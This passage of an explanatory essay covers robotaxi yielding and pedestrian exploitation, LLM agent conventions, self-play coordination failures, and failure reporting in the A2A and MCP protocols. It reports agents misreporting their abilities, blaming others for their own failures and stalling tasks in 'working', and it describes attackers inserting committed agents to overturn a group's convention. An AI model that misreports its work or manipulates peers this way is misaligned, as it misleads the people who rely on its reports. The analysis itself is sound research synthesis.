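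People can also discover this without being told. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which a player's car and an automated car met at a one-lane bridge 20 times. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way, but the automated car backed off whenever the player drove at it. Of the 18 players who always faced this cautious car, 16 forced it back, usually after a few rounds, and all 16 did it again. Only about a third of the 18 thought their driving had been fair.

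Nobody could get hurt in this game, and the players were paid for speed, so it probably exaggerates how many people would do the same on a road. None of these studies followed pedestrians over time in a city with many robotaxis, which would be the most direct test of Millard-Ball's prediction.

Robotaxis also don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Fowler had taken one step off the curb and stopped. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward motion.

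### Driving more assertively

By late 2025, Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", one of its product directors told Bindley (2025) for *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. For example, a Waymo may now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. The director considered this assertiveness necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

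The change also harms some people who weren't taking advantage of the cars. One man told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. The car also becomes harder to predict, at least until people learn its new behavior. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), an experiment on merging, all the drivers who noticed that the automated cars behaved differently changed their own driving. Many became more careful around cars that seemed aggressive, but the drivers' responses were almost evenly divided.

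If a car that drives assertively still brakes for anyone in front of it, a determined person can force it to stop. Its driving style then deters mainly people who are unsure whether it will brake or who don't want to test it.

### Random and deliberate penalties

Designers could deter people who know that the car will brake by adding a small chance that it won't. In the crossing game, that chance must be at least 1/101, or about 1%. But some people will step out regardless, because they are children, drunk or looking at a phone. If 100,000 of them do so in a year, a 1% chance means the cars hit 1,000 people, which no company or regulator could accept.

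Soni and Fox discuss a gentler threat, in which the vehicle comes uncomfortably close without touching anyone. A milder penalty has to be more frequent, however. If the penalty costs the pedestrian c, and crossing first is still worth 1, the chance of receiving it must be at least

1 ÷ (1 + c)

That is 25% when c = 3 and 50% when c = 1. The cars would have to frighten a large share of the people who step out, including some who have a right to cross. A company could publish these odds without weakening the threat, since a pedestrian who knows them still can't tell what the next car will do.

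Cooper and his coauthors tried a predictable penalty with another group of players. If a player forced the automated car back, the car honked and then blocked the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round. Of the 31 players in this group who forced the car back at least once, 17 (55%) did it again, compared with all 16 in the group without penalties. On a real road, a car that blocked a bridge would also delay everyone waiting behind it, and it would have to recognise the offender the next time they met. Honking can also disturb residents, as it did in 2024 when Waymos honked at one another at night in a San Francisco neighborhood for two and a half weeks.

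### Cameras, fees and fences

Recording is more useful against attackers than against pedestrians who cross in front of the cars, because an attacker has clearly broken the law. The rider surrounded by e-bikes felt reassured that the car's cameras were filming the men. But a recording helps only if someone uses it. In May 2026, two vandals shattered the windshield of a Waymo while a passenger was trapped inside for about ten minutes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo refused to give him the video, and that the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Prosecutors have acted in other cases, such as in 2025, when they charged a man with felony vandalism over four incidents involving Waymos.

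More surveillance also affects people who never attack a car. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) describes how police in San Mateo, California, took two teenagers from a Waymo after the company reported suspected criminal activity.

A higher charge for missed rides would be a simple way to deter mass orders like Walz's. A charge of $50 per ride would have cost the group $2,500, but customers who were just running late would also have to pay $50. A limit on how many cars Waymo sends to one dead-end street would do less harm to honest customers.

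Cities could also keep pedestrians and cars apart. Millard-Ball mentions removing crosswalks, fencing off sidewalks and punishing jaywalkers. These measures would keep traffic moving, but people on foot would have to take detours, and fences would not stop a group on e-bikes. Arnold (2018), in *Driverless cars on collision course*, compares fencing off roads to the jaywalking laws of a century ago and prefers to give walkers and cyclists more of the street. In Millard-Ball's version of that alternative, passengers would get out at the edge of busy shopping districts and walk the rest of the way.

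### When secrecy helps

Pedestrians can exploit a driverless car's caution only if they can recognise the car, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes in its account of Millard-Ball's paper. Suppose that driverless cars always yield, human drivers yield 80% of the time, and nobody can tell them apart. If a share s of the cars is driverless, the chance that the next one yields is

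s + 0.8 × (1 − s)

This exceeds 100/101 only when s is above about 95%, so pedestrians do better to wait even if just one car in twenty has a human driver. Waymo's cars already stand out because of the sensors on their roofs, and turquoise marker lamps would make every automated car recognisable. Pedestrians could then pick out the cars that are likely to yield, a drawback to weigh against the lamps' value to other drivers.

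A company can't keep how its cars behave secret for long if people can easily test them. Safe Street Rebel needed only one successful attempt to learn that cones worked, and didn't need Waymo or Cruise to explain why. Learning that a car nearly always yields takes longer. A pedestrian who has only seen the cars yield needs about 300 encounters to be 95% confident that they do so at least 99% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That might take one person months, but people who share videos could learn it much faster.

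Anyone can observe where a car stops when it can't continue, so secrecy is more useful for details that outsiders can't easily test and don't need, such as how many simultaneous orders make Waymo suspend service in an area.

A car can also signal that it is yielding without implying that it will yield next time. Waymo (2024) describes symbols on its cars' roof sensors that do this. Pedestrians can cross with more confidence if they wait for the symbol, but stepping out before it appears is still risky. Such displays might encourage some riskier crossing, though. In *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, participants' average willingness to cross away from a marked crossing was 2.4 for an automated car without a display and 2.7 or 2.8 for cars with one, depending on the design.

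## How groups of AI agents form conventions, and how a minority can change them

Many people have learned how driverless cars behave by encountering them on the street. AI agents that deal with one another repeatedly might learn what to expect in the same way, and a standard fallback could then arise without a committee writing it. It isn't obvious that this would work, because the fallbacks used in aviation, on the internet and in power inverters all came from designers or regulators.

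Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed the opposite approach, in which designers choose "social laws" in advance so that programs by different programmers can share one environment. They analysed how useful such laws would be for mobile robots. For example, a law might forbid robots to drive on the left side of a corridor, which leaves each robot fewer decisions to make while moving. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that this approach assumes agents obey the law, but if each agent has a different designer, obeying may not be in every agent's interest. A convention that agents reach by themselves partly avoids this problem, because each agent follows it for its own benefit.

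### The naming game

Researchers often study how conventions form with the *naming game*, in which a group has to agree on a name for something. Each agent keeps a list of names, which is empty at first. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives the classical rules:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and the other as listener.
2. The speaker sends a random name from its list, or a new name if its list is empty.
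3. If the name is on the listener's list too, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If it isn't, the listener adds it.

No agent can observe the whole group. The agents' lists first fill with rival names, then pairs begin to agree, and finally one name quickly takes over. The number of meetings this takes grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents. A group ten times as large therefore needs about 32 times as many meetings, or about three times as many per agent.

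In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a version of this game with language models. When two agents met, each chose one letter from the same set of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt contained the rules and a record of its last five meetings, but no mention of a wider group.

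The researchers tested groups of 24 copies of the same model, using Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, the groups came to agree on a single letter, and with every model except Llama 2 they did so within 15 rounds. A round has as many meetings as there are agents, so 15 rounds is about 30 meetings per agent. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents took a similar number of rounds, and groups could also agree when they had all 26 letters to choose from.

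### Preferences that only the group shows

The groups chose some letters more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good. To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to Q or M and compared the first choices of agents with no memory to the letter that whole groups settled on.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
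| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference at first. The evidence of a group preference is very strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

The preference comes from how agents respond to earlier matches and mismatches. A Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats a letter that has just matched, and almost always switches after a mismatch. But after two mismatches in a row, it picks M 85% of the time if its last partner chose M, and picks Q only 45% of the time if its last partner chose Q. By the third meeting, M has a 56% share, and its lead grows because agents repeat letters that have just matched.

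A company that tested its agents one at a time could therefore find no preference and still be surprised by what a group of them does. This is a reason to test how agents' fallbacks work in a group before anyone relies on them.

### Whether the agents already knew the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that the agents may just have reproduced published research from their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice.

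Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this strategy would keep a group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. When they questioned the models, every answer assumed a single opponent rather than a group. They also pointed out that agents following a memorised script would not abandon an established letter, but their own agents did when a minority kept using another one.

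This last argument is good, but the criticism still matters for fallbacks. If familiarity with the game helps agents agree, they may do worse when they face a kind of failure that nobody has written about.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that agents can agree with almost no negotiation. Ten of twelve small open models usually formed a convention. With five of them, agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always by choosing the first name on a list that every agent saw in the same order. When each agent got the list in its own order, groups of these five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to reach a convention. Bin Tareaf attributes the remaining speed to copies of a model preferring the same names.

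Trivial changes to the prompt could also prevent agreement. Groups of agents running one model formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described each agent's persona in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same description as a table.

Agents from different companies can't count on shared preferences to the same extent. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how well more than 20 models coordinate with no communication or practice, by choosing an answer that others are likely to choose too. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If m_j of n players choose option j, this is

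the sum over all options of m_j × (m_j − 1) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

For example, if eight of ten agents stop after a failure and two carry on, the probability that two agents chosen at random will do the same thing is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 64%.

The models often did as well as people or better. They did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture, though asking for the most culturally relevant answer largely fixed this. Models from one family agreed with each other more often than mixed groups did. More reasoning didn't help. One model, for example, often produced a long argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Even if agents all consider stopping the obvious fallback, they might stop in different ways, because "stop here" and "pull over first" are both reasonable and neither is clearly the one that others will choose.

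### How a minority overturns a convention

After a group had settled on Q or M, Flint Ashery and his coauthors introduced *committed* agents, which always chose the other letter. The table shows what share of the group had to be committed before the rest switched.

| Model | To replace Q | To replace M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

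The groups had 24 agents, except the Llama 3 groups, which had 48 agents with shorter memories and only three runs per test. One committed agent among those 48 was enough to replace the convention Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, while replacing the convention M in a Llama 2 group required more than half the agents to be committed. A similar earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25% committed members. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven small models. It was 20% for two and at least 30% for the other five.

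The safe number of hostile agents seems to depend on the model and the convention. Flint, Aiello and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Indirect tipping* (2026), using newer models and a mathematical description of large groups. With one DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% of the agents could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

An attacker may also need fewer agents if it promotes a third convention before its real target. In one case with a Qwen model, replacing a convention directly took a committed group of 17% of the agents, but a group of 14% could do it by briefly promoting a third convention and then switching to the target. Switching too late left the population on the third convention, and switching too early left it on the original one. Fewer than 10% of the indirect routes through one fully established intermediate convention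 needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

Suppose a company's agents have learned from one another to release a shared file when they fail. An attacker who wants the file to stay locked could add agents that always keep it locked, and the others might start to copy them. A fixed rule resists this pressure. TCAS, for example, would still use the transponder address to break a tie however many aircraft behaved oddly. An operator could also use committed agents for defense, by including some that always follow the published fallback so that the agents that learn from their partners continue to learn it.

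### When the safer convention wins

The names in these experiments were all worth the same, but one fallback may be much better than another. In 1993, the economist Peyton Young studied which conventions last when agents sometimes make mistakes. In Young's model, each agent usually chooses the best response to a sample of what others have done recently.

Suppose two warehouse robots lose contact with their controller during a joint delivery. Each can go to a meeting point to finish the job or return to its dock. The table shows what a robot gains from each choice.

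| | The other goes to the meeting point | The other returns to its dock |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the meeting point | 4 | 0 |
| Return to the dock | 3 | 3 |

Both conventions are stable because each robot does best by doing what the other does. Everyone would be better off if all the robots went to the meeting point, but docking is safer because it is worth 3 whatever the other robot does. Going to the meeting point is worth 4p, where p is the probability that the other robot also goes there, so it is the better choice only if p is above 75%.

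Suppose each robot remembers ten recent choices by others. If robots normally meet, three remembered mistaken returns to the dock are enough to make a robot switch to docking, because its expected payoff from meeting falls to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, less than docking pays. If they normally dock, a robot has to remember eight mistaken trips to the meeting point before it switches to meeting. If each choice has a 10% chance of being a mistake, a robot's memory will contain at least three mistakes about 7% of the time, but at least eight only about four times in ten million. In the long run, the group will therefore spend nearly all its time docking, although meeting pays more.

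Economists call the safer convention *risk-dominant*. Bokrantz explains Young's theory with a similar game, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993), published the same year as Young's work, also found that continual random changes greatly reduce the number of conventions that can last.

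*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) recounts two later findings that limit the theory. Switching from one convention to another can take an extremely long time, and any stable convention can prevail under some pattern of mistakes. The second finding matters for machines because a software bug can make many of them err in the same direction at once.

If the theory holds, trial and error should tend to produce cautious fallbacks such as stopping. These are often sensible, but the cars that stopped in Wuhan's fast lanes show that they aren't always best. A designer could program every warehouse robot to go to the meeting point from the first day, without waiting for a lucky run of mistakes. But a robot would do better to dock if more than a quarter of the others ignored the rule, so a published fallback that depends on cooperation needs high compliance.

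### Agents that fail with strangers

Agents can also develop conventions during training. In *self-play*, an agent practises with copies of itself. This method has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but in cooperative games it often leads to conventions that agents from other training runs don't share.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show why agents trained separately can fail to coordinate. Two players each pull a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. In self-play, agents learn to agree on one of the nine and get 1 every time. Two agents from separate runs have only a one in nine chance of having learned the same lever, so their average reward is 0.11. They could get 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which is the only one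 that strangers can single out.

Their remedy, *other-play*, shuffles the labels of equivalent options during training, so that an agent can't rely on an arbitrary choice among them. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, and let φ be a random relabeling. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings.

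Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players can see one another's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. One self-play agent used a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took it to mean "play your second card".

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
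| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable. All four kinds of agent look equally good with their training partners, so testing them with those partners would not reveal the problem. Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the agents, averaging 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

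*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a stricter remedy, in which agents at the first level of training interpret hints only by their literal content. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored almost as well with unfamiliar agents trained by the same method (20.41) as with their training partners (20.52). Other-play agents scored higher with their training partners (23.98) but lower with unfamiliar ones (17.36).

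In recent tests, agents trained by self-play still do worse with unfamiliar partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports scores from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With unfamiliar partners, the score of a standard self-play method fell from 158 to 32 in one kitchen and from 287 to 41 in another. In a third, more cramped kitchen, it fell only from 253 to 187.

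An experiment in *PopGen* (2026) comes closer to a real failure, because the partner did only part of the work. It plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. The self-play agent put no onions in the pot either, so there was no soup to serve. An agent trained for a wider range of partners added about five onions per game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners in training, and reports better results with people than earlier methods achieved.

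Other-play also seems to work when programmers implement it differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compared eleven versions of the training program in the cooperative game Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions. The researchers wrote all the versions themselves, so versions from independent companies might differ more, and they tested only one game. The companies would also have to agree to use other-play, which would give them a published standard for training their agents but not for how the agents behave.

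Even agents that coordinate well with one another may do badly with people. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often plays in the card game Hanabi would fail if players used only the literal content of hints and the cards they could see. Pairs of people failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted, which suggests that they read more into hints than their literal meaning. Pairs of simple rule-based AI agents failed about as often as predicted. When people played with each of three AI agents, their plays were about equally risky by this calculation, but 14% failed with an agent that chose its hints by reasoning about intent and 34% failed with one that didn't.

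### Why agreeing on how to fail is harder

The language-model agents needed about 30 meetings each to agree on a letter, and they could learn from every one. Failures are much rarer. If one meeting in 1,000 involves a failed partner, an agent needs about 30,000 meetings to see 30 failures. An agent that remembers only its last five meetings would have a failure in memory 0.5% of the time, so it would usually have forgotten the last failure before the next occurred.

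Mistakes are also more serious. A mismatch in the naming game carried a 50-point penalty, but two drones that wrongly guess each other's fallback may collide. After each meeting in the game, both agents knew which letter the other had chosen. But an agent whose partner goes silent may not know whether the partner has crashed, is waiting or has lost its connection, so it can't easily tell which fallback it has observed.

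Simulation would remove some of these obstacles, since developers can make simulated failures as frequent as they like without putting anyone at risk. But agents that practise failing only with copies of themselves may develop private conventions, as the Hanabi agents did. Developers could reduce this risk by training agents with varied partners, including some that stop halfway through a task. They could then publish the fallback that works best with unfamiliar partners, so that people and other companies' agents don't have to discover it through accidents.

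## How AI agents tell each other that a task has failed

Before companies can publish how their agents fail, the agents need a common way to report that they have failed. Suppose a furniture maker's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent to quote a price for 400 oak table tops and reserve them until the evening. The supplier's agent reserves them in the warehouse system, then finds that its price database is down. It can't quote a price, but the table tops are still reserved.

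The two agents might use the *Agent2Agent protocol* (A2A), a standard way for one agent to hand work to another. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and more than 150 organizations support the protocol, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). A2A doesn't give agents access to each other's tools, memory or plans, so the purchasing agent depends on what the other agent reports.

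### Nine task states

A2A keeps track of each piece of work as a *task*. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines nine states for a task, which would mean the following for the quote:

| State | Situation | What the purchasing agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has received the request | Wait, or ask to cancel |
| Working | It is preparing the quote | Wait, or ask to cancel |
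| Input required | It needs more information | Send the information under the same task |
| Authentication required | It needs credentials | Supply them |
| Completed (final) | The quote is ready | Collect it |
| Failed (final) | An error ended the task | Start a new task |
| Canceled (final) | Someone canceled the task | Start a new task |
| Rejected (final) | The supplier's agent decided not to do it | Start a new task or go elsewhere |
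| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Check again |

A final state closes the task for good. If the purchasing agent sends another message to a failed task, it gets an error.

Here the supplier's agent should report "failed". The buyer can then tell that the work has stopped, as other processors can when one of Schneider's fail-stop processors fails. But a fail-stop processor also leaves behind storage that the others can read, and the buyer can't look into the supplier's warehouse system to find out what happened to the reservation.

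"Rejected" also leaves it unclear whether the agent did any work. An agent may reject a task after starting it, once it determines that it can't or won't continue, even though the word suggests that nothing happened.

If the supplier's agent needs a delivery address, it sets the task to "input required", and the buyer has to act next. A task's status consists of the state, an optional message and an optional timestamp. It has no field for how long the agent will wait or what will happen to the reserved stock if the buyer never answers.

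### When no report arrives

By default, a buyer's call to a supplier's A2A agent stays open until the task reaches a final state or the agent needs something. That works for a quote that takes five seconds, but Ghumare warns against it for a twenty-minute job, because the connection may time out before the job ends. The buyer then can't tell whether the agent is still working, has crashed or never received the request. It can request a list of its tasks and their states, as long as the supplier's system still responds.

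Sending the request again is risky. Suppose the connection breaks when the purchasing agent places a firm order for 400 table tops, and in 40% of such cases the order has already got through. Resending it then carries a 40% chance of buying 800, while giving up carries a 60% chance of buying none. The supplier's agent could make resending safe by recognising the repeated message from its identification number, but A2A makes this optional. A buyer would therefore gain a lot from knowing in advance whether a supplier's agent does it.

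If the buyer asks to cancel a task, the supplier's agent will try to stop it, but the task may already have finished or reached a stage where the agent can't stop it. If the buyer asks about a task and gets the error "task not found", the task may have expired, never existed, or finished before the supplier deleted the record. This vagueness is partly deliberate. The specification advises agents to give the same answer about a task that doesn't exist and one that belongs to someone else, so that outsiders can't learn about other customers' business.

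A buyer can also register a web address to receive updates. The supplier's agent must try to deliver each update at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures. The text messages that accompany a change of state are even less dependable, because a buyer that loses its connection and reconnects may have missed some, such as a note that the table tops are still on hold. A2A Protocol therefore warns against relying on these messages for critical information.

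### Errors from tools and websites

The supplier's agent may reach its price database through another standard, the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which connects agents to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates two kinds of error. A *protocol error* is a problem with the form of the request or with the server, which the model is unlikely to be able to fix. A *tool execution error* includes feedback that the model can use to correct its request, for example that a departure date must be in the future. The distinction is useful but rough, because a failure in an outside service, such as the price database, also counts as a tool execution error even though the model can't fix it by changing the request.

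Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five states for slow tool calls: working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled. "Completed" has a different meaning than in A2A. It includes calls that end in a tool execution error, and "failed" is only for protocol errors. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, presents this as a clearer separation of the two kinds of error. It makes sense for software that delivers results, because the error message did arrive. But a programmer who copied the tool's "completed" into the A2A task after such an error would be wrongly telling the buyer that the quote is ready.

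An MCP server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request. If the supplier's agent cancels a slow reservation this way, both programs can follow the rules and still leave 400 table tops on hold, with no agent keeping track of them.

An MCP task comes with a suggested interval between status checks and an expiry time, after which the client may treat the task as unusable and the server may mark it as failed or delete it. The expiry time makes the possible consequences of a long delay known from the start, although the server can change it later.

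Ordinary websites have simpler signals. Code 503 means that a service is unavailable, and code 429 means that the client has sent too many requests. With either code, the server can suggest how long to wait in a field called Retry-After. A2A allows agents to include such advice but doesn't require it. Its specification also lists an exceeded rate limit among the system errors, with 500 and 503 as example codes. A buyer that sends too many requests may therefore get the same code as one whose supplier has broken down. If a supplier gives many buyers the same waiting time, they will all retry together unless each adds a random delay.

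### What the messages leave out

Both protocols can report that a task is over, but they have few standard fields for what a neighbor needs to know next.

| What the other side needs to know | A2A | MCP tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Has the work ended? | Four final states | Three final states |
| Which steps had the agent completed, and did it undo them? | No field | No field |
| Will it try again by itself? | No field | No field |
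| When is it worth checking or trying again? | Optional waiting time | Suggested interval between checks |
| What happens if a question goes unanswered? | No field | Expiry time for the whole task |
| Whom can a person contact? | Optional company name and website | No field |

The most important information that a "failed" message omits may be which steps were completed. If ten purchasing agents each receive this message and leave a reservation for 100 table tops in place, a supplier with 1,000 in stock appears sold out even though it hasn't sold any.

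Model Context Protocol recommends that when a tool creates something that lasts, such as a shopping basket, the tool's description should state how long it lasts, for example that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. The supplier could likewise state how long its reservations last. The warehouse system would then release the table tops on time even if the agent that reserved them had crashed, so the buyer wouldn't have to rely on that agent to cancel the reservation.

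An agent can also put any of the missing details in a text message or custom data. Language models read free text well, so standard fields might be unnecessary if agents write accurate reports and make good use of the ones they receive.

### A study of agents with private information

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) compared what AI agents told each other with records of what they had done. It covered over 2,500 runs and 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent worked for a different person or organization, in a sealed environment with its own documents, tools and passwords. No agent could finish the job alone, and they could cooperate only by sending messages. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

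They identified 20 failure modes. Five concern finding other agents and delegating work to them, five concern keeping a shared and accurate picture of the facts, four concern checking claims, and six concern conduct, such as leaking private information or colluding. For each mode they named the part of the system where a change would help most directly, which isn't necessarily where the fault began. These are the modes that bear most on reporting a failure:

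| Failure mode | Where a change would help |
|---|---|
| An agent reports that it lacks an ability it has | Harness |
| An agent keeps asking after others have replied "unavailable" | Model |
| An agent submits its final result while a request is still open | Protocol, harness |
| An agent reports a document as missing without asking the agent that has it | Model |
| Two agents file records that contradict each other | Protocol |
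| An agent accepts a claim without checking it | Model, mechanism |

The *harness* is the software that runs the model and its tools, and the *mechanism* is the set of rules for the exchange, such as an automatic test before a software release. For the 14 modes outside the conduct group, the researchers suggest changing the model in ten, the protocol in five, the harness in three and the mechanism in three. Half of these modes have two suggestions. Better failure messages would therefore help with some of the problems, but probably with fewer than better models would.

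The study doesn't estimate how common each failure mode is. Its one clear finding on frequency is that no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to label the runs, with people checking the important labels, so they may have missed some cases. They also ran each model only in software that suited it, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the software's.

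A false failure report can spread if no one checks it. In one run, only one agent on the team could reach the web. When its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, the agent reported that it had no usable access and suggested asking others. It never tried a command-line request, which worked for an agent in another run of the same kind, and the team scored zero. Even perfect error codes would not have helped, because the agent was wrong about what it could do.

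Some agents also blamed others for failures of their own. In a customer-service run, the coordinating agent marked a case as pending because several departments' agents "did not issue records", although it had never sent the marketing agent a message.

Timing also caused problems. In one legal task, the lead agent waited for messages four times, then filed its memo. The specialist that held the expert report had been waiting for a colleague, and it sent its assessment only after the lead had closed the exchange. The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, current A2A software can't distinguish a pending request from a deadlock, in which each agent is waiting for another.

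Filing too early became more common in larger teams, as one would expect. If each specialist has a 90% chance of replying before the lead stops waiting, a lead with one specialist files too early 10% of the time. With four specialists, the figure is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

A published maximum response time would help, because the lead would know how long it is worth waiting for each specialist.

Some agents reported failures very well. One agent, which had to record finished goods in a company's stock system, reported that the system had accepted the quantity and the raw materials used but had canceled the last step, so the finished stock was still at zero. The agent also described a repair, said it hadn't made it yet, and asked whether to go ahead. Its report covered most of what the standard fields leave out. In another run, an automatic test of a software release reported the size of the error,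 the releasing agent explained how to submit a corrected version, and the release later passed.

The method of delivery seemed to matter little, since replacing A2A with a simple message relay didn't change the results in any consistent way. The researchers want protocols to include structured fields for what an agent can do, where its information came from and what it may disclose. The same reasoning supports fields for unfinished work and retries. But the study didn't test whether any of these fields improves results, and an agent that ignores a plain "unavailable" might ignore a structured one too.

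### Who could require better reports

The furniture maker can improve its own agent but not the supplier's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents have. The tiers would affect the quote as follows:

| Tier | The two agents | Who could require a published fallback |
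|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Belong to one company | The company |
| Federated governance | Trade in a marketplace with agreed rules | The marketplace and its members |
| Open environment | Meet on the open internet | No single organization |

Reid and colleagues argue that, with each tier, controls depend less on a single company and more on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. In the federated tier, new failures come from conflicting incentives. For example, a supplier's agent might leave a hopeless task in the "working" state so that the buyer doesn't go to a competitor. A marketplace could set a time limit for that state and suspend members whose agents exceed it, which a lone buyer can't do.

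The report also warns that language-model agents sometimes fabricate answers and misstate their confidence, so an agent's account of its own failure is weaker evidence than a record from the warehouse system. Companies can't always rely on people to resolve failures either. The report lists the danger of oversight becoming overloaded faster than humans can intervene, which is roughly what happened to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

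One of the gaps it identifies is a lack of standards for agent identity. Such standards matter for fallbacks too, because a buyer can't hold anyone to a published promise without knowing which company runs the agent.

### Publishing a fallback on an agent's card

A2A already gives agents a place to describe themselves. Each agent can publish an *Agent Card*, a file at a standard web address that lists its skills, how to reach it and which optional features it supports. The card has no standard field for fallback behavior, but it allows *extensions*, which anyone can define. An extension can carry its own settings in a form that other agents' software can read. The supplier could use one to publish something like this:

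1. Trigger: the agent has had no price from its database for ten minutes, or no answer from the buyer for an hour.
2. Announcement: it sets the task to "failed" and lists the steps it had completed.
3. Action: it releases any reserved stock within five minutes and does not retry.
4. Ending: the buyer may send a new request or call the sales desk.

With this information, the purchasing agent could wait at most fifteen minutes after the database failed and then order elsewhere with little risk of paying for 800 table tops.

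The supplier could also mark the extension as required. Its agent would then refuse requests from any buyer whose software doesn't declare support for it. This would ensure buyers' software can read the fallback, but it would turn away customers, so most suppliers would probably make the extension optional.

MCP may soon have a similar place for such statements. Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap*, published in August 2026, reports that a working group is developing "server cards", which would let a client learn about a server without connecting to it. Broad support for these protocols is not evidence that companies publish their fallbacks. A2A has the support of 150 organizations, but a valid A2A card can omit fallbacks.

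A buyer also needs a reason to believe the card. A2A lets a company sign its card digitally, which shows who published it and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent will behave as described. Under MCP, client software must treat a tool's description of its own behavior as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Some claims are easy to test. If a card lists support for live updates, the buyer can request some and see whether they arrive. But the buyer can't test a fallback until something fails, unless the supplier offers a way to simulate a failure.

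### The case for waiting

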